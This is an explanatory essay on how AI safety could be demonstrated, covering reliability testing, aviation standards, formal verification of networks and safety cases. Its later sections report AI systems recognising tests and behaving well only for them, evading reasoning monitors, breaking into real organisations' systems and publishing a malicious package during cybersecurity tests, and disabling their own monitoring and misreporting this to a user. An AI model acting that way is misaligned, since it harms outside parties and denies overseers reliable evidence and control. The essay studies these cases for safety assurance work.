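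The formula also applies to people. A new airline pilot's 1,500 hours without an accident would alone show, with 95% confidence, only that she has fewer than one accident per 500 hours. Passengers expect a far lower rate because they know how earlier pilots with similar training have done. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that a tester who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Any greater confidence must rest on other grounds.

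The calculation is valid only if the failure rate stays constant, so nobody may change the program during the test, even to fix it, since a bad fix can make it much less safe. Testers must also recognise every failure. Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. A program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to the other. This is a particular worry for AI systems that meet new kinds of input every day, and a greater one for any that behave differently when they detect a test.

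One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini tried this on data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew nearly fourfold, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the others take much longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

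Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

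Testing can be enough for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A network that reads medical scans can process millions of them quickly, but somebody would first have to collect millions of representative scans and establish the right answer for each.

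### Accounting for every line

Aviation regulators therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for software. They generally expect manufacturers to follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that grades software by how bad its failure would be and lists 71 objectives for the most critical grade. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

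Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also write tests, taking the expected results from the requirements rather than the code, and record which parts of the code the tests run. If the tests never run a particular line, the engineers must find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the line may have no purpose, in which case they remove it. If the line belongs to an option that the aircraft doesn't use, they must show that it can't run by accident.

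For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision matters. Suppose a program deploys reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and at least one of the two pilots has pulled a lever. Four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground? | Captain's lever? | Co-pilot's lever? | Deploys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
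| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and their results differ, so that condition affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the captain's lever, and tests 3 and 4 for the co-pilot's. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but engineers can often show that each condition matters with only 11 tests.

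This amounts to a high explanatory standard, because somebody must be able to give a reason for every line. It still doesn't establish that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* projects so far. Someone who began with no opinion of it should expect the next project to succeed with probability

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

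After ten successes out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Tracing code to requirements also can't show that a requirement is foolish. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX's software relied on one sensor because people had designed it that way.

### What to trace when nobody wrote the weights

A trained network would pass some of these checks, but only because they examine the program that runs it, which is a short loop that multiplies and adds. An engineer can trace every line of that program to a requirement, and a single input may exercise all of them. Complete coverage would not show whether the network mistakes a lorry for the sky, because that depends on the weights, which nobody can trace to a requirement.

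Treating each neuron as a decision doesn't help much. If each of 300 neurons can be on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test. Testers can show that each neuron can affect the output, but they can't judge whether it does so correctly, because nobody specified what the neuron was for. An engineer also can't safely delete a neuron that does nothing in the tests, because it may matter in a case the tests left out.

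SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aerospace standards, have had a joint committee working on this since 2019. In August 2025 it aimed to publish guidelines for machine-learning components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, by June 2026. Under the committee's approach, engineers trace the data and the model as a whole instead of the individual weights. They specify the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and check that the trained model performs well enough under all of them. They then treat the trained model as a design and use more conventional methods to show that the software on the aircraft implements it faithfully. The guidelines are meant for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they fly. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study of what the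 guidelines lack for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a target date of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules that link aviation to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the first proposal concerns AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In its guidance, EASA also asks for explanations, but mostly ones useful to a particular person, such as a pilot who has to decide whether to follow a system's advice and doesn't need to know what each neuron does.

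EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety. That will be hard to demonstrate for a component whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Under DO-178C, engineers make up for the weakness of testing by accounting for every line of code. If they assess a network only as a whole, they lose that safeguard and again depend heavily on tests. They can keep the network away from critical tasks, use a conventional program to override it, or try to prove some of its properties mathematically.

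### A proof of 8,700 lines

Formal verification covers every case a program could face, as a geometry proof covers every triangle, instead of checking a sample. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney finished a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows.

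"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" describes a kernel in three layers: what it should do, how it should do it, and the C code itself. The researchers proved that the code can do only what the second layer permits, and that the second layer permits only what the first does. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or write to the wrong part of memory. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and the whole project took some 20 person-years. Ordinary testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the attempt to prove it correct found another 144.

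Most of the work went into finding invariants, statements that stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that two objects in memory never overlap. These are close to an explanation of why the kernel works, and the team could find them because people had designed the kernel with a proof in mind.

The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that several hundred lines of lower-level code were correct, and that the processor behaved as its manual described. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but nobody can prove that a physical chip matches its description. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which the proof had not covered.

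### What do such proofs establish?

Computer scientists had argued about this long before seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis claimed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because they read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not simply because the proof has been written. This process also tends to expose mistakes. De Millo and his colleagues thought nobody would do this with proofs about programs, because they are long and tedious. They also thought that specifications of real programs would be about as long and messy as the programs themselves.

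The philosopher James Fetzer shared their scepticism but not their reasons. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he pointed out that mathematicians can all accept a faulty proof, so their agreement isn't what makes a proof valid. His own objection was that "program" can mean either an algorithm, which is a mathematical object one can prove theorems about, or a physical process running on a machine, whose behaviour no theorem can guarantee. Several computer scientists wrote angry letters to the journal, partly because most of them had never claimed that a proof could guarantee what a machine would do.

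The seL4 proof largely answers the objections of De Millo and his colleagues. Nobody has to read its 200,000 lines, because a program called Isabelle checks them, and Isabelle's core is small enough for experts to examine. The objection about specifications holds up better, because people do have to read the specification, which at nearly 5,000 lines is more than half as long as the code.

Fetzer's point about the gap between a model and the real thing still stands, though it is less damaging than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini accept it too, and note that engineers in other fields cover the gap with safety margins. A proof about a bridge also assumes that the steel matches its description. But the seL4 proof replaced vague trust in a whole program with a short list of assumptions that people can test separately.

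### Proofs about neural networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, and tried it on an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The system, a version of ACAS Xu, used 45 small networks in place of a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, to choose among five pieces of advice. One requirement was that the network must never advise that all was clear if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges. Reluplex proved that several such requirements held and found an input that violated another.

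It could do this because each neuron is simple. A ReLU, the type of neuron in these networks, passes on its input if that is positive (the neuron is "on") and otherwise outputs zero (it is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which are easy to analyse. The number of on-off combinations makes the analysis difficult, so the tools avoid considering most of them.

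Suppose a network computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

and we want to prove that *f* never exceeds 0.6 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so a rough calculation shows only that *f* is at most 1. That isn't good enough, so we split the problem at 0.5. Below 0.5 the second neuron is off and *f* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above it both neurons are on and *f* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. We have now proved the claim for infinitely many inputs by considering two cases. In a large network, rough calculations leave many neurons undecided, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of cases.

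The tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly contest in which researchers compare them. The contest still includes the drone problems, some of which originally took days or never finished, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

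The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which let just a single pixel vary. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. They have about 70,000 weights each, while a mid-sized language model has 32 billion, more than 400,000 times as many. They classify only about 60% of their test pictures correctly. The tools have to show that an answer stays the same if no colour value in a picture changes by more than one part in 255.

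Makers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on a network that classified 83.5% of a set of small pictures correctly. For only 66.0% of the pictures could a tool prove that the answer was right and would stay the same if the picture changed by up to two parts in 255. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the same pictures correctly, but without this guarantee.

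Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck gave none. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a network can behave differently from its mathematical description when a result is very close to a limit. This is the kind of gap Fetzer warned about. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

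Finding something worth proving is harder. An engineer can state what a drone should do when another aircraft approaches, because the inputs are distances and speeds. Nobody can write a formula for "a picture that contains a pedestrian", so researchers usually prove only that small changes to particular pictures don't change the software's answer. One set of contest problems involves chatbots that must admit to being machines. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30, and a small network uses them to decide whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The tools try to prove that the small network answers correctly everywhere in a box that contains many rewordings of a question. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

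### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Verifiers like these mostly work by dividing a problem into cases until each is easy. Someone who knows how a network works may be able to skip most of the cases. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove how accurate such a network is by trying them all.

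The researchers also had a mechanistic explanation of the networks. Each one pays most attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attended to. A proof can use this explanation by checking that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones and that the copying works, which takes far fewer calculations than trying every combination.

The shorter proofs guaranteed less than the networks' actual accuracy. The explanation behind them left out many small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that these all push the answer in the wrong direction at once. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees, so the strength of the guarantee can be used to score an explanation, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. Interpretability researchers badly need such a measure. But the irregularities are likely to add up in larger networks,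 and nobody has produced a useful proof of this kind for a full-sized language model.

### An explanation that beats testing

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, no longer requires certainty. Its paper *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation of a network should let a computer predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as testing it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing.

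If one tests a network on *N* random inputs and takes the average, the expected squared error is

variance of the output / *N*

The explanation has to do at least as well, in about the time it takes to run the network *N* times, and it may be about as long as the network. The proposal requires the explanation to do well on average over many questions about the network, so that no one can simply write the right answer into the explanation.

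We want this because rare failures pose the same problem here as they did for Butler and Finelli. Suppose a disaster happens only if three things go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can show from the network's structure that the three are independent, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million tests in all, whereas waiting for the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸. But the calculation depends on independence, an assumption that failed in the experiment with 27 versions of a program.

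Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for untrained networks with random weights. Their method calculates the average and spread of the activations in each layer, and how they vary together, from those in the layer before, without running inputs through the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were 10 to 100 times as efficient as testing. Events as rare as one in 570,000 would usually not appear in about 5,700 tests, but with the same amount of computing, the method estimated their probability with a typical error under 30%.

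The method worked less well in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most elaborate versions did worse than testing. It also has good guarantees only for random weights, while the networks people want to understand are trained. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a similar method is possible for any network, if one knows how it was trained. One could then estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play. Even if they are right, the result would be an estimate and not a proof, so a regulator would need some other reason to believe it when testing can't confirm it.

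The condition about training matters because full access to a network's weights may not be enough to explain it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading it than from running it. A network's weights might hide their structure in the same way, so the researchers plan to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Only the makers, or someone they let in, can do that. If the plan works, it will strengthen the case for demanding a training record from makers, because the record would help explain what the network learned as well as how it came about.

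### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that no person could check by hand. Many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof gave them little idea why the theorem was true. Proofs about neural networks are usually like this. A verifier can prove that a network avoids collisions by splitting the problem into a million cases and settling each one, but nobody will learn from the proof how the network avoids them.

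The Alignment Research Center writes that its explanations, too, may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, since they are meant for an algorithm to read. Such an explanation could still be mechanistic, but no person would understand the network from it.

A proof could be enough for a regulator who wants to rule out a danger. If a small, trusted program has checked that a drone's network never advises "all clear" when another aircraft is approaching head-on, knowing which neurons are responsible adds little safety. Understanding why the network works is more useful to the engineers, because it gives them a better idea of what to repair if a proof fails or the requirement changes.

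People do have to understand what has been proved, and under what assumptions. For the drone, that is a statement about distances, angles and speeds. To prove that a language model would never help anyone do serious harm, somebody would first have to define "serious harm" mathematically. The Alignment Research Center's plan needs a precise function that scores how good or bad a model's outputs are, and the overview of its work calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

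## Can a system be shown safe without explaining how it works?

Most uses of AI involve dangers that nobody can define exactly enough for a proof of safety. Regulators of nuclear power stations, oil platforms and military aircraft have long accepted something less strict, called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An explanation of how the system works can be part of the evidence, but so can tests, past performance and expert judgement.

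### From rules to arguments

Safety law once consisted mostly of detailed rules. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, quotes a 1965 British regulation that required an appointed person to test every safety device on a power press after its tools were set and before the factory used it. Such rules suit a machine that thousands of factories own better than they suit a nuclear reactor, because few other reactors may share its design and its operator knows it far better than any inspector does. Under a safety case regime, the operator must identify the dangers, decide how to control them, and persuade an independent regulator, who can forbid the activity, that the controls are adequate.

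Britain applied safety cases early to nuclear plants, which need a licence under a 1965 act. An adequate safety case is a standard condition of the licence. In *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) begins his history with the Windscale reactor accident in the late 1950s and points out that the industries involved already had safety standards, often based on fixed codes. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a poisonous release at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

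Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from preparing the case, which is sometimes the first time an operator has systematically analysed how an installation works. On one platform from the 1970s, the operator discovered long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Having to argue that a system is safe can therefore lead an operator to explain how it works, even if the regulator never asks for an explanation.

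A safety case can also become paperwork that misses real dangers. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who prepared it largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and they missed the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, recalled that his team studied 30 years of the aircraft's history and found seven factors that combined to cause the loss. Engineers could have explained every part of the Nimrod, so opacity was not the reason the safety case failed.

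### What the standards ask for

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says the reasoning in a safety case should run from claims through arguments to evidence. One claim it gives as an example is that a reactor's fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. An argument for this might be that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below the temperature at which they weaken, even if a pump stops. The evidence would include calculations and test results. ONR doesn't prescribe a format and tells inspectors not to insist on one. The guide replaces two older ones, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the regulator wants safety cases to become "practical, operational documents" again.

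The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) uses a similar definition. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The evidence can be factual, historical or analytical, or come from tests or judgement. The minimum includes evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements are the right ones, and that the staff in key roles are competent, but it does not include a mechanistic explanation of the system.

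ONR's nuclear inspectors expect more. They say a safety case should rest on a "sound understanding" of the plant's physical and chemical processes, its engineering and the ways it can fail. This is close to requiring an explanation of the mechanism, which would be hard to give for a trained network. But a nuclear safety case also makes claims about people, for example that an operator will notice an alarm and close a valve in time. For these claims, the guide mentions training records and data on human performance. A safety case can therefore include a physical explanation of a pump but assess its operator purely on behaviour, without explaining how the operator's brain works.

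A network seems more like the operator than the pump. However, data on human performance is useful partly because next year's operators will be much like this year's. The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors who rely on past experience of a system to show that the experience still applies to the updated version. An AI company would struggle to show this after retraining a model.

### A safety case for a level crossing

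Suppose a railway wants a trained network to watch 500 level crossings through cameras, and to turn the signals red when a vehicle is stuck on the track. A separate radar does the same job. The railway expects 50 vehicles a year to get stuck in front of an approaching train, and wants to show that both systems will miss the same vehicle less than once a century. Its safety case might make five claims:

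| Claim | How an account of the network's mechanism could help | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than one stuck vehicle in 1,000 | It shows what the network looks for, and that stuck vehicles always have it | 3,000 staged obstructions without a miss |
| The tests resemble real use | It shows that the network compares the scene with an empty track, so unfamiliar vehicles also count | Trials in all seasons, and a ban on use in other conditions |
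| The radar catches nine in ten of the vehicles that the network misses | It shows that the two systems fail for different reasons | Joint tests in the conditions that each system finds hardest |
| If the camera or computer stops working, the signals turn red | It adds nothing, because this depends on the wiring | The circuit diagram and a test of the wiring |
| The system stays safe after an update | It shows that retraining left the relevant part of the network alone | Repeating the tests after every update |

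Based on the first claim alone, the network would miss a vehicle about once in 20 years (50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year). If the radar catches nine in ten of those, both would miss a vehicle about once in 200 years, which meets the target. The 3,000 staged obstructions give 95% confidence in the first claim, by the same formula engineers use for flight hours.

The second claim is easier to get wrong. Suppose the network has learned to recognise vehicles by their headlamps. It could pass all 3,000 tests if the testers left the lights on, yet miss a vehicle with a flat battery, which is more likely to get stuck and less likely to have its lights on. A tester might think to try this case, but someone who had found the headlamp detector inside the network could spot the problem without thinking of the case first.

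An explanation would save the most work on the third claim. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the radar catches at least nine in ten of the network's misses, the railway would need to see it catch about 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the network misses one vehicle in 1,000, that would take about 29,000 staged obstructions. If engineers could show that the network fails only in fog, they could test the radar in fog and finish in a week.

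The railway could still make a reasonable case for safety without explaining how the network works. To compensate, it would need more tests, a second system and a narrower range of uses. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model is much less able to compensate in these ways, because customers can use the model for almost anything.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024 two groups proposed using safety cases for advanced AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a company might make into four kinds: that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge the system safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues argued that companies could use safety cases to make their own decisions and governments could require them, much as regulators of other dangerous industries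 do.

Arguing that a system is safe because it is unable to do severe harm requires the least explanation of how it works. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 16 tests of whether a model could act by stealth and understand its own situation. They argued that a model that failed them would almost certainly be unable to do severe harm by scheming against its developers. This argument is reasonable and doesn't require looking inside the model, but it no longer applies once models are capable enough to pass the tests.

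After that, a company has to argue that its model would not do harm. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. The report relied mainly on how the model behaved in audits, its limited ability to plan without writing its plans down, and Anthropic's monitoring. In early 2026 Anthropic promised to publish such risk reports every few months.

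Researchers have mostly used evidence from inside models to check the behavioural evidence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activations associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns and ran the tests again, the model behaved worse in some cases. This showed that the model's good results depended partly on recognising the test, and the researchers could learn this without explaining how the model made its decisions.

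The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly allows evidence about mechanisms but does not require a mechanistic explanation. A company that signs it has to report why it considers the risks of its most powerful models acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The company also has to give evaluators adequate access, which can include access to a model's activations.

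### When a system can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the movements of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed every official test, but the results gave no evidence of how much they emitted in ordinary driving.

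A little arithmetic shows how much a test loses when a system can recognise it. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A misbehaving model that can't recognise tests has only a 1% chance of passing them all, while a good model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is bad falls to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

If a bad model has a 50% chance of recognising the tests, and always behaves well when it does, its chance of passing rises to 50.5%, and the probability that a model that passes is bad rises to about 5.3%. If a bad model always recognises the tests, passing is no evidence of safety, and that probability stays at 10%.

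Recent models often do recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tried to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card (the report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026). The model's output included so many remarks about probably being in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

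OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra distinguishes "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, from "oversight gaming", in which such reasoning would undermine what the result is supposed to mean. One test checked whether Astra would exploit a planted weakness. Astra reasoned about the test in about half of the runs it passed. In 6.8% of those, or 3.4% of all passing runs, its written reasoning suggested that it was behaving well for the sake of the test. These figures exclude any reasoning it did not write down. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly when testers had told it to try, although it broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass.

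Behavioural tests still have some use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that when it improved its models' performance on tests built from real failures, the models also behaved more safely in real use. This is consistent with the models either not recognising those tests or behaving in much the same way when they did.

People also behave better when someone is watching. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues put electronic counters on soap and gel dispensers in a Toronto hospital and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often within sight of an inspector. Similarly, a pilot on a test flight may fly more carefully than usual because she knows an examiner is sitting beside her.

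Airlines cope with this partly by using flight recorders to review ordinary flights as well as examinations. Pilots also want to land safely when no examiner is present, because they are on board. Tests of skill are also less affected by this problem than tests of character, because a pilot who can't land in a crosswind can't do it for an examiner either. Tests of an AI model's abilities have a similar advantage, except that a model might deliberately do badly.

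So the difficulty isn't unique to machines, and some of its remedies don't require explaining how the system works. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and others later worked out how the software recognised the tests. An AI company can likewise monitor its models in real use, but monitoring finds a problem only after it has occurred, so it is a poor way to rule out a catastrophe. The company also knows less about what a model would do unobserved than an airline knows about its pilots, which makes evidence from inside the model more valuable.

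### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

Kästner and Crook argue that showing a system is safe requires explaining how it works, at least where the stakes are high, because neither tests nor explanations of single answers show how the system will behave in new situations. They want researchers to find out how the system's parts work together, so that people can predict its failures and intervene precisely.

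Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have revealed this. A method that highlighted the label as the important part of the picture wouldn't have explained why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. A network that scanned luggage for weapons could be dangerous if it had the same weakness.

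The CLIP example shows that knowledge of a mechanism can suggest a test nobody had thought of. But understanding a few neurons was enough to prompt this one, and confirming the idea took only a pen and a sticky label, so the example doesn't show that safety requires an account of the whole system.

Their best evidence that researchers can achieve this kind of understanding comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah and his colleagues studied. They worked out how a group of neurons with about 50,000 weights detects curves. One of them then set the weights of a similar detector by hand, and it responded to pictures much as the trained one did. An explanation good enough to rebuild the part would be excellent evidence in a safety case. But detecting curves is easier to define than honesty, and this was one circuit in the early layers of a small network.

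To the objection that biologists don't understand brains either, Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have far better access to artificial networks and can design them to be easier to study. They accept that their approach would be slow and expensive, but suggest that this could be an advantage, because requiring some mechanistic explanation would give democratic politics time to react. That is a reason to slow down, but a waiting period would provide the same time and be less expensive.

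A more practical objection is that current interpretability methods aren't reliable enough for this role. Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to detect deceptive AI with high confidence, because it leaves much of a model unexplained and because failing to find a hidden aim doesn't show that there is none. He thought it could still be useful as one safeguard among several.

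The earlier arithmetic supports him. After the model passed tests that a bad model has an even chance of recognising, the probability that it was bad was still about 5.3%. Suppose an examination of the model's activations would catch 80% of bad models and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.2%. Without the tests, the examination would have reduced the original 10% only to about 2.4%. The 1.2% figure assumes that bad models that recognise tests are no better than other bad models at escaping the examination. Nobody knows the true detection rate, since researchers have had to practise mostly on models they trained to have hidden aims.

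### Explaining an incident afterwards

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models seemed to have believed the real targets were part of the simulation, since their written reasoning regularly described them that way.

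In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident. It admitted that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was "what Claude said it believed". In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

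The investigators tested the first explanation by rerunning parts of the incident:

- They showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
- They added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed itself to the malicious package. Its reasoning then acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of about 11%, but it went on acting outside the test environment about as often as before.
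- They reminded the model to attack only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit that it might be doing real harm when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%). Anonymous surveys often show a similar pattern in people.

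Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Evidence from inside the model weakly supported this conclusion. The model described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of those, output from a tool that translates activations into English suggested that the model represented the situation as real. Because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated, the company called these results inconclusive on their own. The company said it generally trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience with them, even though relying on written reasoning had just misled the company.

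This explanation is more like the French investigators' account of the confused crew of flight 447 than their account of the frozen sensors. It describes tendencies and the conditions that bring them out, but it doesn't identify the parts of the network responsible. The company also found no single cause in the training. Still, access to the network let the people studying it replay the moments before a harmful action with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a pilot.

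In these incidents, the models did real harm while describing the real world as a test. People usually worry instead that a model will behave well because it has recognised a test. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act outside a simulation.

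The record is a poor basis for a safety case. Pre-release tests did not reveal how serious the problem was. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted that reasoning too. But the first claim to fail was a simple one about the setting, that the tests had no internet connection. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and engineers could have checked the isolation without knowing anything about how Claude works.

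In October, OpenAI had less of an explanation to offer for two incidents at the company, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match the code it was copying from, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

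According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has begun making the monitors harder to disable, which it can do without settling the question. But the answer matters a great deal for a safety case. If the agents are overzealous, clearer instructions may solve much of the problem, and a clean monitoring record is still good evidence. If they tend to evade monitoring, a clean record could mean that an agent behaved well or that it had turned the monitor off.

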